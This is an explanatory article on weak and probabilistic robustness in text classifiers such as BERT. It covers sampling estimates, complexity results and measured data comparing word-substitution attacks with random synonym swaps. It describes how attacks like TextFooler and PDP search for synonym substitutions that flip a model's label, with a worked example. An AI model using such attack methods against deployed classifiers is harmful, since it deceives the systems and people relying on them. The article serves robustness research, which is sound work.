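# Weak robustness in deep language models: why models that fail against crafted attacks survive most other changes to a text

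## Two kinds of robustness in a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the correct label when somebody alters the text in a way that should not change the label, such as by replacing "boring" with "dull". Strong robustness requires the correct label on every permitted alteration of a text, while weak robustness requires it only on most of them, with the threshold at two thirds.

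In *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "weak robustness" for text models. They had found that networks an attacker could fool on many texts still correctly labeled the great majority of randomly altered texts.

### Scores and margins

A classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. BERT, a language model from Google that appears in most of the experiments on weak robustness, shows how this works. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. During pre-training the network learned from unlabelled text, largely by filling in words that the researchers had hidden. During fine-tuning they added one new layer for the task at hand and adjusted all the parameters on labelled examples. For classification, the network condenses the whole text into a single vector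 $C$, and the new layer multiplies that vector by a matrix $W$ with one row per label. A function called softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

The margin is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. If the network scores a favourable review 0.80 for positive and 0.20 for negative, the margin is 0.60. A new wording that moves the scores to 0.55 and 0.45 shrinks the margin to 0.10 but doesn't change the predicted label, which changes only when the margin drops below zero.

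A text with a large margin may still be vulnerable to small changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. Random changes to a prompt can push a network's internal values in a consistent direction, so that the average altered prompt lies away from the original, possibly much nearer to the boundary between two labels. The margin on the clean text is then a poor guide to the margin on its variants.

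### Swapping words for synonyms

A perturbation is a change to an input text that is meant to leave its correct label unchanged. Typos and paraphrases qualify, but research on weak robustness has mostly used word substitution, because a list of allowed substitutes lets researchers count the possible changes. Huang and colleagues built their lists automatically. For each word, they looked up synonyms with the same part of speech in HowNet, a dictionary that organises words by elementary units of meaning. They kept the five synonyms closest to the original word according to word embeddings, which are numerical vectors that lie close together for words used in similar ways.

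*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of small wording changes that reverse a model's prediction. One review in the test data complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the network's label from negative to positive, although any human reader would still take the sentence as a complaint.

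Other substitutions break a sentence's grammar or change its meaning. Jin and colleagues list a faulty output in which "shows", in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another, was replaced with "testify". When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the correct answer, since a running kid need not be a girl. Jin and colleagues also asked people to label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), cites work in which a significant portion of perturbed texts did not keep their label. Some of the errors that experimenters attribute to a model may therefore come from the synonym list.

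### Crafted and non-crafted perturbations

A crafted perturbation is a change to a text found by searching for one that alters the model's prediction. An attack is a program that runs this search. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, needs no access to the model's parameters. It submits variants of the text and uses the scores the model returns to choose the next substitution.

A non-crafted perturbation is a change to a text that nobody chose with the model in mind. A computer may draw it at random from the synonym lists, or it may arise in ordinary use, when a writer prefers "film" to "movie", someone makes a typo, or a translation program picks an unusual word. The survey by Wang and colleagues similarly divides research on robustness between noise made deliberately to deceive a model and naturally occurring differences in data. Their natural differences also include dialects and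 new subject areas, which go well beyond small edits to a given text. *CDAE* (2026), a paper on keeping sentence representations stable under perturbation, describes earlier work as concentrated on attacks and defences, with less work on natural changes.

Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as any perturbed text that the model labels wrongly. The definition doesn't specify how the text is found, so both random sampling and attacks can produce adversarial examples. Crafted and non-crafted perturbations may therefore come from exactly the same set of texts and differ only in how they are chosen.

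### The definitions

Let $X$ be a text, $y^*$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. For each replaceable position $p$ in the text, let $S(X,p)$ be the set of allowed words there, including the original one. The perturbation space is the set of all texts reachable from $X$ by allowed substitutions, up to a maximum number of words $r$:

$$\Omega_r(X) = \{X' : X'_p \in S(X,p) \text{ at every replaceable } p,\ \|X'-X\|_0 \le r\}$$

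All other words stay the same, and $\|X'-X\|_0$ is the number of substituted words. The original text's perturbation space includes the text itself, which has zero substitutions.

Strong robustness means that the model is right on every text in that space:

$$\forall X' \in \Omega_r(X):\ f(X') = y^*$$

Huang and colleagues considered this "every" too strict for some purposes and replaced it with a proportion. The robustness score, PR, is the share of texts in the perturbation space that the model labels correctly:

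$$PR = \frac{|\{X' \in \Omega_r(X) : f(X') = y^*\}|}{|\Omega_r(X)|}$$

Strong robustness is the case $PR = 1$. Weak robustness is the condition

$$PR > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The threshold of 2/3 is partly a convention. According to Huang and colleagues, any value above 1/2 would have worked, and they chose 2/3 as the simplest fraction above it. They add that a model that is right only slightly more than half the time is hardly confident in its results. They also had a practical motive, because their defence takes a vote over random variants of a text, and the number of variants it needs grows without limit as PR approaches 1/2.

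Each property is defined for a single model, text, synonym list and value of $r$. Saying that BERT is weakly robust means that the condition for weak robustness holds around a large percentage of the texts in a test set.

### A case with 27 texts

Suppose a review reads "A dull film with a weak plot and a silly ending", and that three of its words are replaceable, each with two synonyms:

- dull, boring, tedious
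- weak, feeble, thin
- silly, foolish, daft

Three options in each of three positions give $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ texts. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 26 of them negative but labels the version with "tedious", "thin" and "daft" positive. Then PR is 26/27, or about 0.963. Strong robustness fails because of the single error, but weak robustness holds. It would hold with up to eight errors, since 19/27 is above two thirds, but not with nine, since 18/27 is exactly two thirds.

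A person who picks one of the 27 texts at random has about a 3.7% chance of seeing the model fail, but someone who tries all 27 is certain to find the failure.

Whether a classifier is strongly robust can depend on the limit $r$. One of the 27 texts is the original, six differ from it in one word, twelve in two words and eight in all three. Allowing at most two substitutions leaves 19 texts and excludes the misclassified one, so the same classifier is strongly robust. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) call the largest $r$ at which a model classifies every text correctly its maximum robustness radius, here 2. PR depends mainly on heavily altered versions, because it counts every text in the space equally and 20 of the 27 differ from the original in two or three words.

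Real perturbation spaces are far larger. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that the number of possible changes grows exponentially with the length of the text. Huang and colleagues allowed substitutions in up to 25% of the words, which is 53 words in a review of 215. If 53 of the words have five synonyms each, those positions alone give $6^{53}$ combinations, more than $10^{41}$. If the classifier got one in every thousand of these texts wrong, PR would be 0.999, but the space would still contain over $10^{38}$ adversarial examples.

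The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an adversarial example. It counts original texts, whereas PR counts variants of one text, so both can be high at once. If a thousand reviews all behaved like the one about the dull film, an attack that always succeeded would have a success rate of 100%, and PR would still be 0.963 around every review. A successful attack proves that strong robustness fails for that text, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better search might have found an adversarial example.

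### The test texts and the two models

Huang et al. and Yang et al. ran their experiments on the same three datasets. Two of them, MR and IMDB, contain film reviews labeled positive or negative. Each item is a single sentence in MR and a complete review in IMDB.

The third dataset, SNLI, tests inference. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers only the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three sentences about the scene, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The classifier has to predict whether the caption (the premise) entails the new sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither, which is labeled neutral. For example, a caption about a soccer game with several male players entails "Some men are playing a sport". The experiments on word substitution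 change only the hypothesis, which has about eight words, so few substitutions are possible. People don't always agree on the label. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments for each of some 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed in only 58% of cases, though at least three agreed in 98%.

Two networks were trained on each dataset, a BiLSTM and BERT. The BiLSTM is a small recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory. It is bidirectional, meaning that it processes the text from both ends, and it has a single layer of 150 hidden units. BERT, in the base version, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and was pre-trained on a large amount of text before being trained on the task. Both are small by the standards of 2026. The accuracies in the table come from Yang and colleagues and were measured on unperturbed test texts, so they are clean accuracies.

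| Dataset | Labels | Average words | 25% limit at that length | BiLSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2 | 20 | 5 words | 82.47% | 89.60% |
| IMDB | 2 | 215 | 53 words | 91.23% | 92.27% |
| SNLI | 3 | 8 (hypothesis) | 2 words | 84.43% | 90.50% |

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers treated robustness as a matter of degree before they applied the idea to text. Webb (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating the proportion of inputs for which a network violates a desired property. This proportion shows how common violations are, whereas formal verification, the usual alternative, shows only whether they exist. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the term probabilistic robustness for settings without an attacker. Their condition concerns two nearby inputs drawn at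 random from those a network would meet in practice. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the outputs must differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. They argued that a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable in practice. PR is also probabilistic, but it uses a simpler distribution that gives every text in the perturbation space equal weight, whether or not anyone would write it.

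Yang and colleagues applied the counting approach to word substitution. They wanted to know why a few small, well-chosen changes can fool a well-trained language model that otherwise copes well with the noise in real-world text. Their paper is a companion to the one by Huang and colleagues, and the same two researchers share the lead on both. The team finished it in January 2021 and made it public a year later, and it appeared in the proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023). It defines PR but doesn't use the name "weak robustness" or set a threshold.

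The central question about weak robustness is still why models that fail against crafted attacks survive most other changes to a text, but the assumption that they do survive them needs testing. Yang and colleagues drew conclusions about real-world noise from random synonym swaps, but people who mistype or rephrase do not pick words from a synonym list with equal probability. Zhou and colleagues, working with language models of about eight billion parameters, start from the observation that changes in a prompt's format or spelling can noticeably lower a model's performance even when no attacker designed them.

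## How to measure the share of changes a model survives

For most texts, nobody can compute PR exactly, because that requires a label from the classifier for every text in the perturbation space. A sentence with 20 replaceable words, five synonyms for each and a limit of five substitutions has about 51.6 million variants. A network that labels 1,000 texts a second would need more than 14 hours to label them all, and no computer could label every variant of a film review that has $10^{41}$ of them.

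### Why counting fails

Exact counting works for very small changes. If $r$ stays fixed, the number of variants grows only as a power of the text's length, and a program can check them all. Yang and colleagues did this for IMDB reviews with up to three substitutions. When BERT labeled every variant correctly, the program couldn't stop early at a failure, and the check took 3 seconds per review for one substitution, about 4 minutes for two, and an hour and 47 minutes for three. The 25% limit allows 53 substitutions in a review of average length.

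A fast way to count all the adversarial examples is unlikely to exist. Finding one is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because a single run of the classifier confirms that a text is an adversarial example. Counting them all is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. These results concern neural networks in general, so some special kind of network might still permit fast counting. One existing method, by Baluta and colleagues, is far from handling a model like BERT, which has 110 million parameters. According to Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, the method works only for networks with binary parameters and takes 20 hours for a single input once the network has more than 50,000 of them.

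### Estimating PR from random draws

Yang and colleagues therefore estimate PR in the way a pollster estimates the share of voters for a party. They draw $N$ texts $X_1, \dots, X_N$ from the perturbation space, giving every text the same chance, and compute the share that the model labels correctly:

$$\widehat{PR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(X_i) = y^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each draw is correct with probability PR, so the estimate is an average of independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average can land far from the true value. For any error $\eta$,

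$$\Pr\left(|\widehat{PR} - PR| \ge \eta\right) \le 2e^{-2N\eta^2}$$

To keep this probability below a chosen $\delta$, set the right-hand side to at most $\delta$, take logarithms and solve for $N$:

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Yang and colleagues chose an error of 0.025 and a failure probability of 0.005. The first factor is then 800, and the logarithm of 400 is about 5.991, which gives 4,794 draws. They used 5,000.

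The size of the perturbation space doesn't appear in the formula, so 4,794 draws are enough for a space of 50 million texts or of $10^{41}$, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. Halving the error to 0.0125 takes 19,173 draws, and an error of 0.001 takes almost 3 million. Making the failure probability ten times smaller, with the error unchanged, raises the number only from 4,794 to 6,636.

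Hoeffding's inequality must also hold when PR is one half, where the draws vary most, so for scores near 1 the estimate is much more accurate than the inequality guarantees. If PR is 0.99, the standard error of an estimate from 5,000 draws is about 0.0014.

### What a uniform draw contains

In the sentence with 20 replaceable words, there are $\binom{20}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ words and $5^k$ ways to replace them. These counts determine which texts dominate the estimate.

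| Words substituted | Number of texts | Share of the space |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 4,750 | 0.009% |
| 3 | 142,500 | 0.28% |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 48,450,000 | 93.8% |

Almost 94% of the texts have the maximum number of substitutions. A sample of 5,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any text with a single changed word. If the model failed on all 100 single-word variants, the ones a person would be most likely to write, PR would drop by two millionths.

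Random sampling can follow other procedures. A program could first pick a number of substitutions from one to five, with equal probability, and then pick the words. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the variants with one substitution, 4% with two, and so on up to 10% with five. Uniform sampling from the whole space gives a score of 0.90, while picking the number first gives 0.94. Both scores are averages over random synonym swaps for the same model and sentence, so readers need to know the sampling procedure to interpret a reported score.

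Heavy changes also make it less safe to assume that the correct label stays the same. If each swap had a 5% chance of altering the meaning enough to change the label, about 23% of texts with five swaps would be scored against the wrong label.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even if all 5,000 draws come out correct, the model may still fail on some of the texts that weren't drawn. If the true share of failures is $q$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^{5000}$, which is above 5% when $q$ is below about 0.0006. A perfect sample therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure share is no more than about 0.06%. In the example with 51.6 million texts, there could still be up to about 31,000 adversarial examples. A sample of 5,000 would almost certainly contain at least one failure if the true share were one in a thousand, but only about one sample in 200 would contain any if the share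 were one in a million.

Sampling can thus refute strong robustness by luck, but it can never establish it.

Researchers who work on images have methods for rarer failures. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, lists several estimators that use multi-level splitting, the technique Webb brought to neural networks. The program draws random variants of an input and keeps those with the smallest margins. It then makes further random changes to those variants and selects again, repeating the process until the margin falls below zero. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives an estimate of the probability of failure. If a tenth of the variants pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million, and it takes thousands of draws instead of millions. However, Webb's estimate has no formal guarantee, as Huang and colleagues note in the 2021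 paper. The technique also needs a way of moving gradually towards failure, which is easier with pixel values than with a list of five synonyms.

### A yes-or-no version

A developer may only need to know whether the share of failures is below some limit. Huang and colleagues defined ε-weakened robustness for this purpose, in work on image classifiers that they completed in November 2020. A network has the property around an input if it gives the correct label on a share of more than $1-\varepsilon$ of all points within a chosen distance. For images with continuous pixel values, "share" means share of the volume. For a finite set such as a perturbation space it means a simple count, so the condition becomes

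$$PR > 1-\varepsilon$$

and weak robustness is the case $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{3}$.

Answering the question exactly is still hard. Huang and colleagues prove that it is PP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PP. A problem is in PP if a fast program that flips coins can answer it correctly with a probability above one half, whatever the input. The program in the proof starts by flipping a coin. On heads, it draws one random variant and answers yes if the classifier labels that variant correctly. On tails, it answers yes with a probability just under $\varepsilon$. The total probability of a yes is half of PR plus almost half of $\varepsilon$, which exceeds one half exactly when PR exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. But the excess can be so small that nobody could run the program often enough to detect it.

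In the rest of the proof, Huang and colleagues show how to build a small network from any logical formula. The network gives one label when the formula is true and another when it is false. Deciding whether the network is robust with $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}$ then amounts to deciding whether most assignments of true and false satisfy the formula, a problem already known to be PP-complete.

PP lies between NP and #P, and Huang and colleagues present the yes-or-no question as easier than counting. It is only modestly easier, because anyone who could answer it exactly for every $\varepsilon$ could find the number of failures by repeatedly halving the range of possible counts. For 51.6 million texts, this would take 26 questions.

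In practice, Huang and colleagues use a hypothesis test. The program draws $N$ variants of the input and accepts the region around it as robust if the share of correct labels reaches a cutoff slightly above $1-\varepsilon$. The test can wrongly reject a region that meets the condition or wrongly accept one that doesn't, and the user caps the probabilities of these errors at $\alpha$ and $\beta$, respectively. Huang and colleagues consider false acceptance more dangerous and control it strictly. They limit false rejections only for regions whose true share exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ by at least a small margin, set to no more than 0.005, because no sample of practical size can distinguish a share just above $1-\varepsilon$ from one just below it. In their experiments, both caps were 0.001.

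The 2021 version miscalculates these error rates because its formulas use $p(1-p)$ as the standard deviation of a single draw, where $p$ is the probability of a correct label. The standard deviation is the square root of that. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the printed formulas give 891 draws and a cutoff of about 0.991. With these values, a network with a failure share of exactly 1% would pass the test about one time in three, when it should pass one time in a thousand. The experiments probably used the same formulas, since their running times vary with $\varepsilon$ roughly as the printed sample sizes do. Using the square root corrects the test but requires about 11,000 draws for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

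The error matters most near the threshold, and the broad experimental result doesn't depend on it. Huang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When random noise could shift each pixel by up to 12.75 on a scale from 0 to 255, more than 90% of the test images met the condition for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Earlier work they cite found that attacks that shift each pixel by at most 8 succeed on almost every image for most popular networks. The gap between crafted and non-crafted perturbations therefore appears in images as well as text.

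### One failure in three

A threshold of 2/3 makes sense for a defence that takes a vote, but it is low for a measure of reliability. In the example with 51.6 million texts, a classifier could fail on 17.2 million and still be weakly robust. If PR were only just above the threshold, someone who submitted three random variants would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one wrong label. BERT mislabels roughly one in ten unaltered MR reviews, so weak robustness allows an error rate among variants of a single review that is about three times the model's error rate on the test set.

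A text can be weakly robust even if the model mislabels the original, because the definition doesn't require the correct label there. In their image experiments, Huang and colleagues looked at the regions around misclassified photographs. For a network called RegNetX, about 4% of these regions passed the test for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even with noise of up to 52.86 per pixel. In those regions, the network correctly labeled nearly all random variants of a photograph it had misclassified.

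Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to tolerance levels of any size because each one is an extra parameter to justify and makes the result harder to interpret. A sample cannot verify the proportion exactly, so a significance level is also needed, and the final claim is about the probability that a probability is low enough. Weak robustness has this problem too. With the guarantee that Yang and colleagues chose, an estimated score between about 0.642 and 0.692 does not settle whether the text passes.

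Zhao would set the limit according to how the system is used. Engineers already do this for equipment such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for which they specify an acceptable probability of failure each time it is needed. A program that sorts film reviews could have a far looser limit. Neither case leads to 2/3, and reporting the whole distribution of scores would let readers apply their own limit.

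### Which changes are likely

Yang and colleagues compare a user's choice among synonyms to rolling a die. But writers prefer common words to rare ones, and someone who picks one formal word will probably pick another.

In the review with 27 variants, the model fails only when "tedious", "thin" and "daft" appear together, so PR is 0.963 regardless of how often writers use those words. If writers chose each word 10% of the time, independently of the others, they would produce the failing text in 0.1% of reviews. If they chose each word 60% of the time, they would produce it in 21.6% of reviews.

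Uniform sampling may understate how often a model survives the synonym swaps that ordinary writers make. Huang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced weak robustness, cite a finding that adversarial examples usually combine less frequent synonyms, which writers would use less often than they appear in uniform sampling. PR could also overstate robustness, because it doesn't count changes outside the synonym list, such as typos.

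The general definition of probabilistic robustness does not assume that all texts have equal weight. In Zhao's version, the researcher specifies how perturbations of an input $x$ are generated, and the score is the probability that the model's prediction for the perturbed input matches its prediction for $x$. PR gives all texts equal weight and compares predictions with the correct label. A model that gives the same wrong label to every variant therefore scores 1 on Zhao's definition and 0 on PR.

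If the distribution of changes is left open, whoever measures robustness has to choose one. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) show how much the result depends on that choice. They tested a ResNet-18 that labeled 90.68% of unaltered images of bowel tissue correctly. Its score was 77.03% under random changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on unaltered images but wasn't consistently more robust. None of these scores alone describes a model's overall robustness, so a hospital would need to know which faults its own scanners produce.

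### When nobody knows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, score a model against a set of admissible distributions instead of requiring one named distribution, and take the lowest score that any of them produces. If the true distribution belongs to the set, the model's true score is at least that high.

For the 27 variants, suppose we know only that writers choose each word independently, between 10% and 60% of the time. The worst distribution within these limits puts 60% on each of "tedious", "thin" and "daft", the words in the failing text, and the score is 0.784. Without limits, a distribution could put all its weight on the failing text, and the score would be zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, when the set of distributions is unrestricted, their measure coincides with adversarial robustness, the counterpart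 of strong robustness for images. The measure therefore differs from adversarial robustness only because of the limits on the set, which anyone using it still has to justify.

To find a bad distribution in practice, they train a small network to produce noise that lowers the classifier's margin. The noise comes from a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, whose centres and spreads the small network adjusts. They then draw fresh noise from the finished mixture and count the correct labels. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 on the pixel scale, they report these scores as percentages of the images that the network labels correctly without noise:

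| Source of the perturbation | Score |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Learned distribution | 76.29% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 0.00% |

The learned distribution falls between crafted and non-crafted perturbations. Each draw is random, but the distribution comes from a search against the model, and nobody has observed sensors or people producing such noise. The drop from 97% to 76% measures how much could go wrong within the limits, not what usually does.

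The estimate can also be too high. Noise that can adapt to each image should be at least as damaging as noise that can't, because adapting is optional, and Wang and colleagues prove this. But in their experiments with seven mixture components, the adaptive noise did less damage, with a score of 84.17% against 73.25% for noise that did not depend on the image. Training had evidently missed the worst distribution available. The published figures are therefore upper limits on the true worst-case score, which weakens the case for calling them conservative.

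All these experiments use images, and most of the earlier work in Zhao's guide is also about image classification. Measuring robustness to word changes would require different distributions, perhaps based on how often each synonym occurs in ordinary writing.

### From one text to many

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for one text at a time. Yang and colleagues estimated PR for 1,000 texts, each with up to a 0.5% chance of an error larger than 0.025, so up to five of the estimates could be expected to have errors that large. To reduce the chance of even one such error to 0.5%, they would have needed 10,320 draws per text.

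The 1,000 texts are themselves a sample, which is another source of error that more draws per text don't reduce. If 97% of them are weakly robust, the share among all similar texts is uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction.

Averaging the scores over all the texts a model meets in use gives a measure of the whole model, which Zhao lists as total statistical robustness. To estimate it, one draws a text, draws a single variant of it, records whether the model labels the variant correctly, and repeats with a new text. Each pair is an independent draw, so 4,794 pairs are enough to estimate the average with an error of 0.025, whereas scoring 1,000 texts separately with 5,000 draws each takes five million runs of the classifier. Mu and Lim also aim at a guarantee for the whole model. Their measure, tower robustness, combines a hypothesis test with the tower law of probability,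 the rule that averaging within groups and then across the groups gives the overall average.

Models with the same average can behave very differently. An average of 0.90 may mean that the model survives 90% of the changes to every text, in which case all the texts are weakly robust. It may also mean that the model survives every change to nine texts in ten and none to the tenth, so one writer in ten gets a wrong answer no matter how they phrase the text.

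## Random word substitutions compared with attacks

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for weak robustness, because they tested the same networks with both attacks and random substitutions, using the same synonym lists. Their strongest attack made BERT misclassify 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews it had classified correctly, changing only 4.52 words per review on average. But when they drew variants at random, 90.66% of the perturbation spaces had a PR above 0.9. For the same model and dataset, Huang and colleagues report a PR above 2/3, the threshold for weak robustness, in 97.61% of spaces.

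Yang and colleagues used three attacks. TextFooler replaces words one at a time, starting with those that matter most to the model's score. SemPSO moves a whole group of altered texts towards a wrong label. PDP (pseudo-dynamic programming), their own attack, keeps the most promising altered texts after each step and discards the rest. Each attack could change up to 25% of the words, the same limit as for the random draws. They attacked every MR test sentence that the model classified correctly (880 for the BiLSTM and 956 for BERT) and 1,000 correctly classified texts each from IMDB and SNLI. PDP had the highest success rate for every dataset and model.

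| Dataset | Model | PDP success rate | Average share of words PDP changed | Spaces with PR above 2/3 | Spaces with PR above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 74.43% | 10.44% | 96.84% | 79.22% |
| MR | BERT | 64.96% | 11.80% | 98.88% | 90.97% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 98.9% | 3.11% | 96.94% | – |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.9% | 2.87% | 97.61% | 90.66% |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 76.4% | 14.91% | 85.95% | – |
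| SNLI | BERT | 84.5% | 15.09% | 96.96% | – |

The shares above 2/3 come from Huang and colleagues, and everything else comes from Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues give exact shares above 0.9 for three of the six rows and show the other distributions only as plots.

BERT is stable under random substitutions on most of the reviews that an attack can make it misclassify. PDP failed to find an adversarial example for 10.1% of the IMDB reviews, and 9.34% of the perturbation spaces had a PR of 0.9 or less. Even if these two groups did not overlap, about 80% of reviews would have an adversarial example that PDP could find, and BERT would still classify more than 90% of each review's random variants correctly. This assumes the two samples came from the same population of reviews, which seems reasonable.

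If an average IMDB review has plenty of replaceable words, nearly every random variant has close to the maximum of 53 substitutions, more than ten times as many as PDP needed. BERT usually keeps its label despite these changes, so PDP doesn't succeed by changing more of the text. Some of PDP's successes may not be real errors, however. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

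How stable a model looks depends on the threshold. On MR, the BiLSTM passes the test for weak robustness for 96.84% of sentences, but its PR is above 0.9 for only 79.22%. This means that for about 18% of sentences, the BiLSTM mislabels between a tenth and a third of the random variants. BERT does so for about 8% of sentences.

### Which texts the scores cover

The shares of weakly robust texts are higher than the models' accuracy on unaltered texts. BERT labels 89.60% of MR sentences correctly, but its PR exceeds 2/3 around 98.88% of them. If the second figure covered the whole test set, BERT would have to be right on most variants of nearly nine in ten of the sentences it originally gets wrong. The shares much more likely describe only texts that the model classified correctly before any substitution. This is an inference, because neither paper states it. Huang and colleagues refer to the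 data in the test set, and Yang and colleagues refer to 1,000 randomly sampled test texts.

The figure of 90.66% also supports the inference. A percentage of 1,000 texts has at most one decimal place, so 90.66% must be a share of some other number, most likely the about 920 reviews that BERT would classify correctly in a sample of 1,000.

The second number is 87.72%, the share of MR sentences that BERT labels correctly with the defence that Huang and colleagues built, which takes a vote over 256 random variants of each text. If PR exceeded 2/3 for 98.88% of all MR sentences, the vote should label almost 99% of them correctly. The comparison isn't perfect because the defence also swaps some words before it draws the variants, but an 11-point gap is hard to explain that way.

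If the published shares cover only correctly classified texts, they are higher than a user should expect for a new text, which the model may misclassify. BERT would be both right on the original and weakly robust around it for about 88.6% of MR sentences (98.88% of 89.60%). The same calculation gives about 73% for the BiLSTM on SNLI.

### Checking every small change

Random draws almost never include variants with only one or two substitutions. Yang and colleagues tested those separately on 200 randomly chosen test texts, by running the model on every variant with up to a fixed number of substitutions. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the model was right on all of these variants.

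| Dataset | Model | 1 word | Up to 2 words | Up to 3 words | Up to 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 64.00% | 42.00% | 28.00% | 22.00% |
| MR | BERT | 80.00% | 60.00% | 43.50% | 32.50% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 84.41% | 68.01% | 54.50% | – |
| IMDB | BERT | 87.34% | 74.09% | 61.52% | – |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 43.10% | 23.13% | 17.48% | 15.37% |
| SNLI | BERT | 28.57% | 11.99% | 7.63% | 6.42% |

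BERT classified 61.52% of IMDB reviews correctly under every substitution of up to three words. For about one review in eight, replacing a single word with a synonym was enough to cause an error. Yang and colleagues didn't report four-word results for IMDB because the check takes too long.

With BERT, only 6.42% of SNLI texts withstood every substitution of up to four words. Four words are half of an average hypothesis, twice the 25% limit, and replacing that many can easily change whether the hypothesis follows from the caption. But most of the failures needed only one substitution, which was enough to produce an error for 71.43% of the texts, and two were enough for 88.01%.

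The two-word results show that crafted and random changes can differ greatly in effect even when the perturbation space is small. For a hypothesis of eight words, the 25% limit allows two substitutions, so the exhaustive check and PR cover the same space. If all eight words were replaceable and had five synonyms each, the space would contain 741 texts:

$$1 + 8 \times 5 + \binom{8}{2} \times 5^2 = 741$$

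In practice it would be smaller, since words such as "the" have no synonyms. BERT makes at least one error in most spaces of this size, but it passes the test for weak robustness in 96.96% of them. The test is lenient, though, since BERT could mislabel 246 of the 741 texts and still pass.

On SNLI too, whether BERT or the BiLSTM is more robust depends on the measure. In the exhaustive checks, 28.57% of texts survive every one-word substitution with BERT, compared with 43.10% with the BiLSTM, and PDP fools BERT more often. On PR, BERT does much better, with 96.96% of spaces above 2/3 compared with 85.95% for the BiLSTM. BERT is therefore more robust on SNLI only when measured by PR, although Yang and colleagues write that it is more robust on all three tasks.

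The two rankings are compatible. Suppose one model mislabels a single variant of every text, while another mislabels half the variants of 15% of texts and none of the variants of the rest. The first model is weakly robust around every text but strongly robust around none. The second is strongly robust around 85% of texts but not even weakly robust around the other 15%. BERT's errors on SNLI seem closer to the first case, with more texts affected but fewer mislabeled variants of each, which would make BERT easier to attack but less likely to fail under random changes.

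### How much an attack success rate depends on the attack

Unlike PR, a success rate depends on the attack used. On the same 956 MR sentences, TextFooler fooled BERT 33.79% of the time, SemPSO 60.67% and PDP 64.96%. Someone who ran only TextFooler might conclude that BERT was strongly robust around most of the sentences, but PDP's successes disprove that.

Even PDP's figure is a lower limit on the share of texts with an adversarial example. The exhaustive check with up to four substitutions found misclassified variants of 67.5% of MR sentences, slightly more than PDP found with a limit of about five. The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because the samples differ and the exhaustive check may have included sentences that BERT mislabels without any change. But a search that tried every five-word substitution would almost certainly find errors that PDP missed.

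Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler and SemPSO again, on samples of 200 texts, to see how well their defence worked. Their results for the undefended models show how unstable success rates are:

| Dataset | Model | TextFooler, first paper | TextFooler, second paper | SemPSO, first paper | SemPSO, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
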